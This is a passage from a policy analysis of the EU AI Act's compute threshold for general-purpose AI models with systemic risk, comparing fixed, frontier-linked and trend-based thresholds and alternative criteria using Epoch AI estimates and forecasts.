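Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list. The table shows how many of those 25 would remain at different thresholds, without adjusting for whether developers offered them in the EU. The last column adds all eight models without numerical estimates.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with estimates | Companies | If all eight others were also above |
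|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (current) | 25 | 12 | 33 models, 12 companies |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | 10 | 6 | 18 models, 6 companies |
| 4.6 × 10^25 (a tenth of Grok-3) | 6 | 5 | 14 models, 5 companies |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 10 models, 4 companies |

The two models that a 10^26 threshold would cover are Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is so uncertain that the threshold could cover only Grok-3.

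With the threshold at a tenth of Grok-3's compute, the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth. The five companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's only model above the threshold was Behemoth, which it was still training, so four companies had released a model above it.

OpenAI and Google each developed four of the eight models without estimates, so these models could raise the model count by up to eight but the company count by at most two. At a threshold of 10^26, they could add both companies, since neither has another model on the list with an estimate that high. At 4.6 × 10^25, they would add no companies, because both are already included.

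The eight models probably did not all exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's evidence for o1, o3 and the three video generators suggests only that they passed 10^25. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more likely to have passed 10^26, but the evidence doesn't show that either did.

Based on these numbers, 10^26 seems too high for mid-2025, even by the standards of those who wanted a change. Erben and colleagues were aiming for 10 to 20 models, and 10^26 would have reached that range only if every uncertain model exceeded the threshold. The Code's drafters had assumed 5 to 15 providers, but only two to four would have remained. A threshold of 3.5 × 10^25 would have covered 10 to 18 models from six companies, which fits both ranges. It would have excluded Mistral's two models and probably kept GPT-5, although Epoch AI's finding gives only an upper limit for GPT-5's compute.

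A threshold of 10^26 may be more suitable by December 2026, because developers will have had another 18 months to train larger models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of the year. But only three models have public compute estimates that high, so the Commission would be relying on a forecast that outsiders have been unable to confirm. The AI Office is better able to check it because it can ask providers for their compute figures.

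Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem permanently. In the same forecast, the median number of models above 10^26 reaches 81 at the end of 2028, about the same as the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. On these figures, raising the threshold tenfold would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The delay would be longer if the largest training runs continued to grow as slowly as the public record suggests.

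### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A frontier-connected threshold would rise with the largest training run, without repeated political decisions. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Any model trained in the next three months would face extra duties if it used at least a tenth as much compute as that model. The regulator could also choose a larger or smaller fraction than a tenth.

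The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the number of new models in each band, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

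The median forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 a year. Over the same period, the median forecast for new models above 10^25 FLOP more than doubles, from 22 to 48 a year. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around the first forecast.

The medians are steady, but the forecasts are very uncertain. The interval for 2028 runs from 7 models to 35. Past counts also varied more than the forecast medians do. The actual count within a factor of ten was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to those years, the intervals contained all four counts, but the median for 2021 was only 9.

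The count for the first half of 2025 is consistent with the forecast of 14 models for the year. Of the 11 models that developers announced in those months, five have estimates of at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute, two have lower estimates, and four have no estimate. Between five and nine models therefore reached that level in half a year, or 10 to 18 a year at the same pace.

A frontier-connected threshold can be lower than the current one. During 2024 the largest known training run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the AI Act's. It would have covered Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which the Act's presumption leaves out. The threshold would have risen ninefold when xAI released Grok-3.

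Jumps like this make it hard for companies to plan. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Corvane, the hypothetical developer, is about to train Birch with 6 × 10^25. That is more than a tenth of the largest run, so the threshold covers Birch, and Corvane hires evaluators and begins work on a safety framework. If a rival then announces a run of 2 × 10^27 just before the quarterly update, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and no longer covers Birch.

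The larger practical problem is that setting the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which developers no longer reliably disclose. A threshold based on public knowledge could therefore stay too low for a long time and then rise suddenly. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading developers might choose what to disclose and when to influence the threshold. For example, a company could publicise one very large run to free its smaller models from the duties.

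The Commission could set the threshold using the confidential figures that providers send it. But if it published a threshold of exactly a tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten and learn a trade secret. The Commission also doesn't automatically receive figures for models that developers keep out of the EU.

Erben and colleagues suggest a more robust alternative, which is to raise the threshold in line with the long-term trend in frontier compute. The trend depends less on any single disclosure. They note that growth of four to five times a year means roughly doubling the threshold every six months. This method can fail too. If the Commission had started from Grok-3 and assumed growth of 4.6 times a year, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^26 by September 2026. Almost no publicly known model would have exceeded it, because the largest known run is roughly that size.

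Because of these problems, Erben and colleagues prefer a fixed threshold that experts review. They suggest reviewing it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how fast algorithms are improving. They also suggest that regulators publish a likely range for future thresholds, so that a company starting a training run of two to six months knows what to expect. Two reviews a year seem feasible, but changing the threshold twice a year would be difficult under EU procedure because Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each change.

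### Alternatives to a higher threshold

The Code's drafters did not rely on a new number alone. In their July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they listed four tools for keeping the duties focused on the most advanced models:

- updating the threshold;
- giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk;
- exploring thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities;
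- publishing enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

A faster way to contest the presumption would help providers of older or weaker models without exempting a model like GPT-5. Providers now find it hard to know whether a challenge will succeed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary, and notes that it is difficult to show that a model will not develop unexpected abilities. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers who have to make their case before training compare the planned model with existing ones.

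Such comparisons should become easier as the best models improve. A provider planning a model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 could point to many similar models that are clearly behind the best. If the Commission published a standard for these cases, it could decide them quickly. It would still receive every notification, so it would keep the early warning it would lose by raising the threshold.

Criteria based on capabilities would be closest to the Act's definition. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capabilities by combining the results of many benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that reduces many scores to a few underlying measures. The Commission could then compare a model's overall score with those of the most advanced models.

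Nobody can run benchmarks on a model that does not yet exist. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the best available way to identify models for closer scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The two approaches work well together, since compute can determine which providers must notify the Commission and benchmarks can determine which models keep the full duties. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) also criticises the Act for relying on a single quantity, which it says departs from the principle that laws should not favour particular technologies.

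The number of users could be another criterion, but it would probably add models instead of removing them. Röttger and colleagues propose that larger providers report their monthly users to the regulator. This would help the Commission find widely used models below the compute threshold, including any that a higher threshold had excluded.

Enforcement priorities would be the quickest of the four tools, since the Commission could publish them without a delegated act. They would also give companies the least certainty, because a provider above 10^25 FLOP would still have the same legal duties and the Commission could change its priorities after a serious incident.

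Kumar and Manning suggest two broader approaches. Governments could lighten the duties for less risky models and hire enough staff to supervise the growing total, or they could narrow the scope of the rules by excluding some models. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to narrow the scope.

The Code already allows some lighter duties, since it says the detail of documents and reports should be proportionate to a model's risks. The AI Office could accept a short report on a model that closely resembles an older one and keep its detailed reviews for models with new capabilities. This would preserve some oversight of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with less work for developers and the office. But the office would have to judge risk case by case, and it is short of staff for that work.

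Hiring more people would help the AI Office with its work, including investigating incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. But France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on companies, and hiring would not do that.
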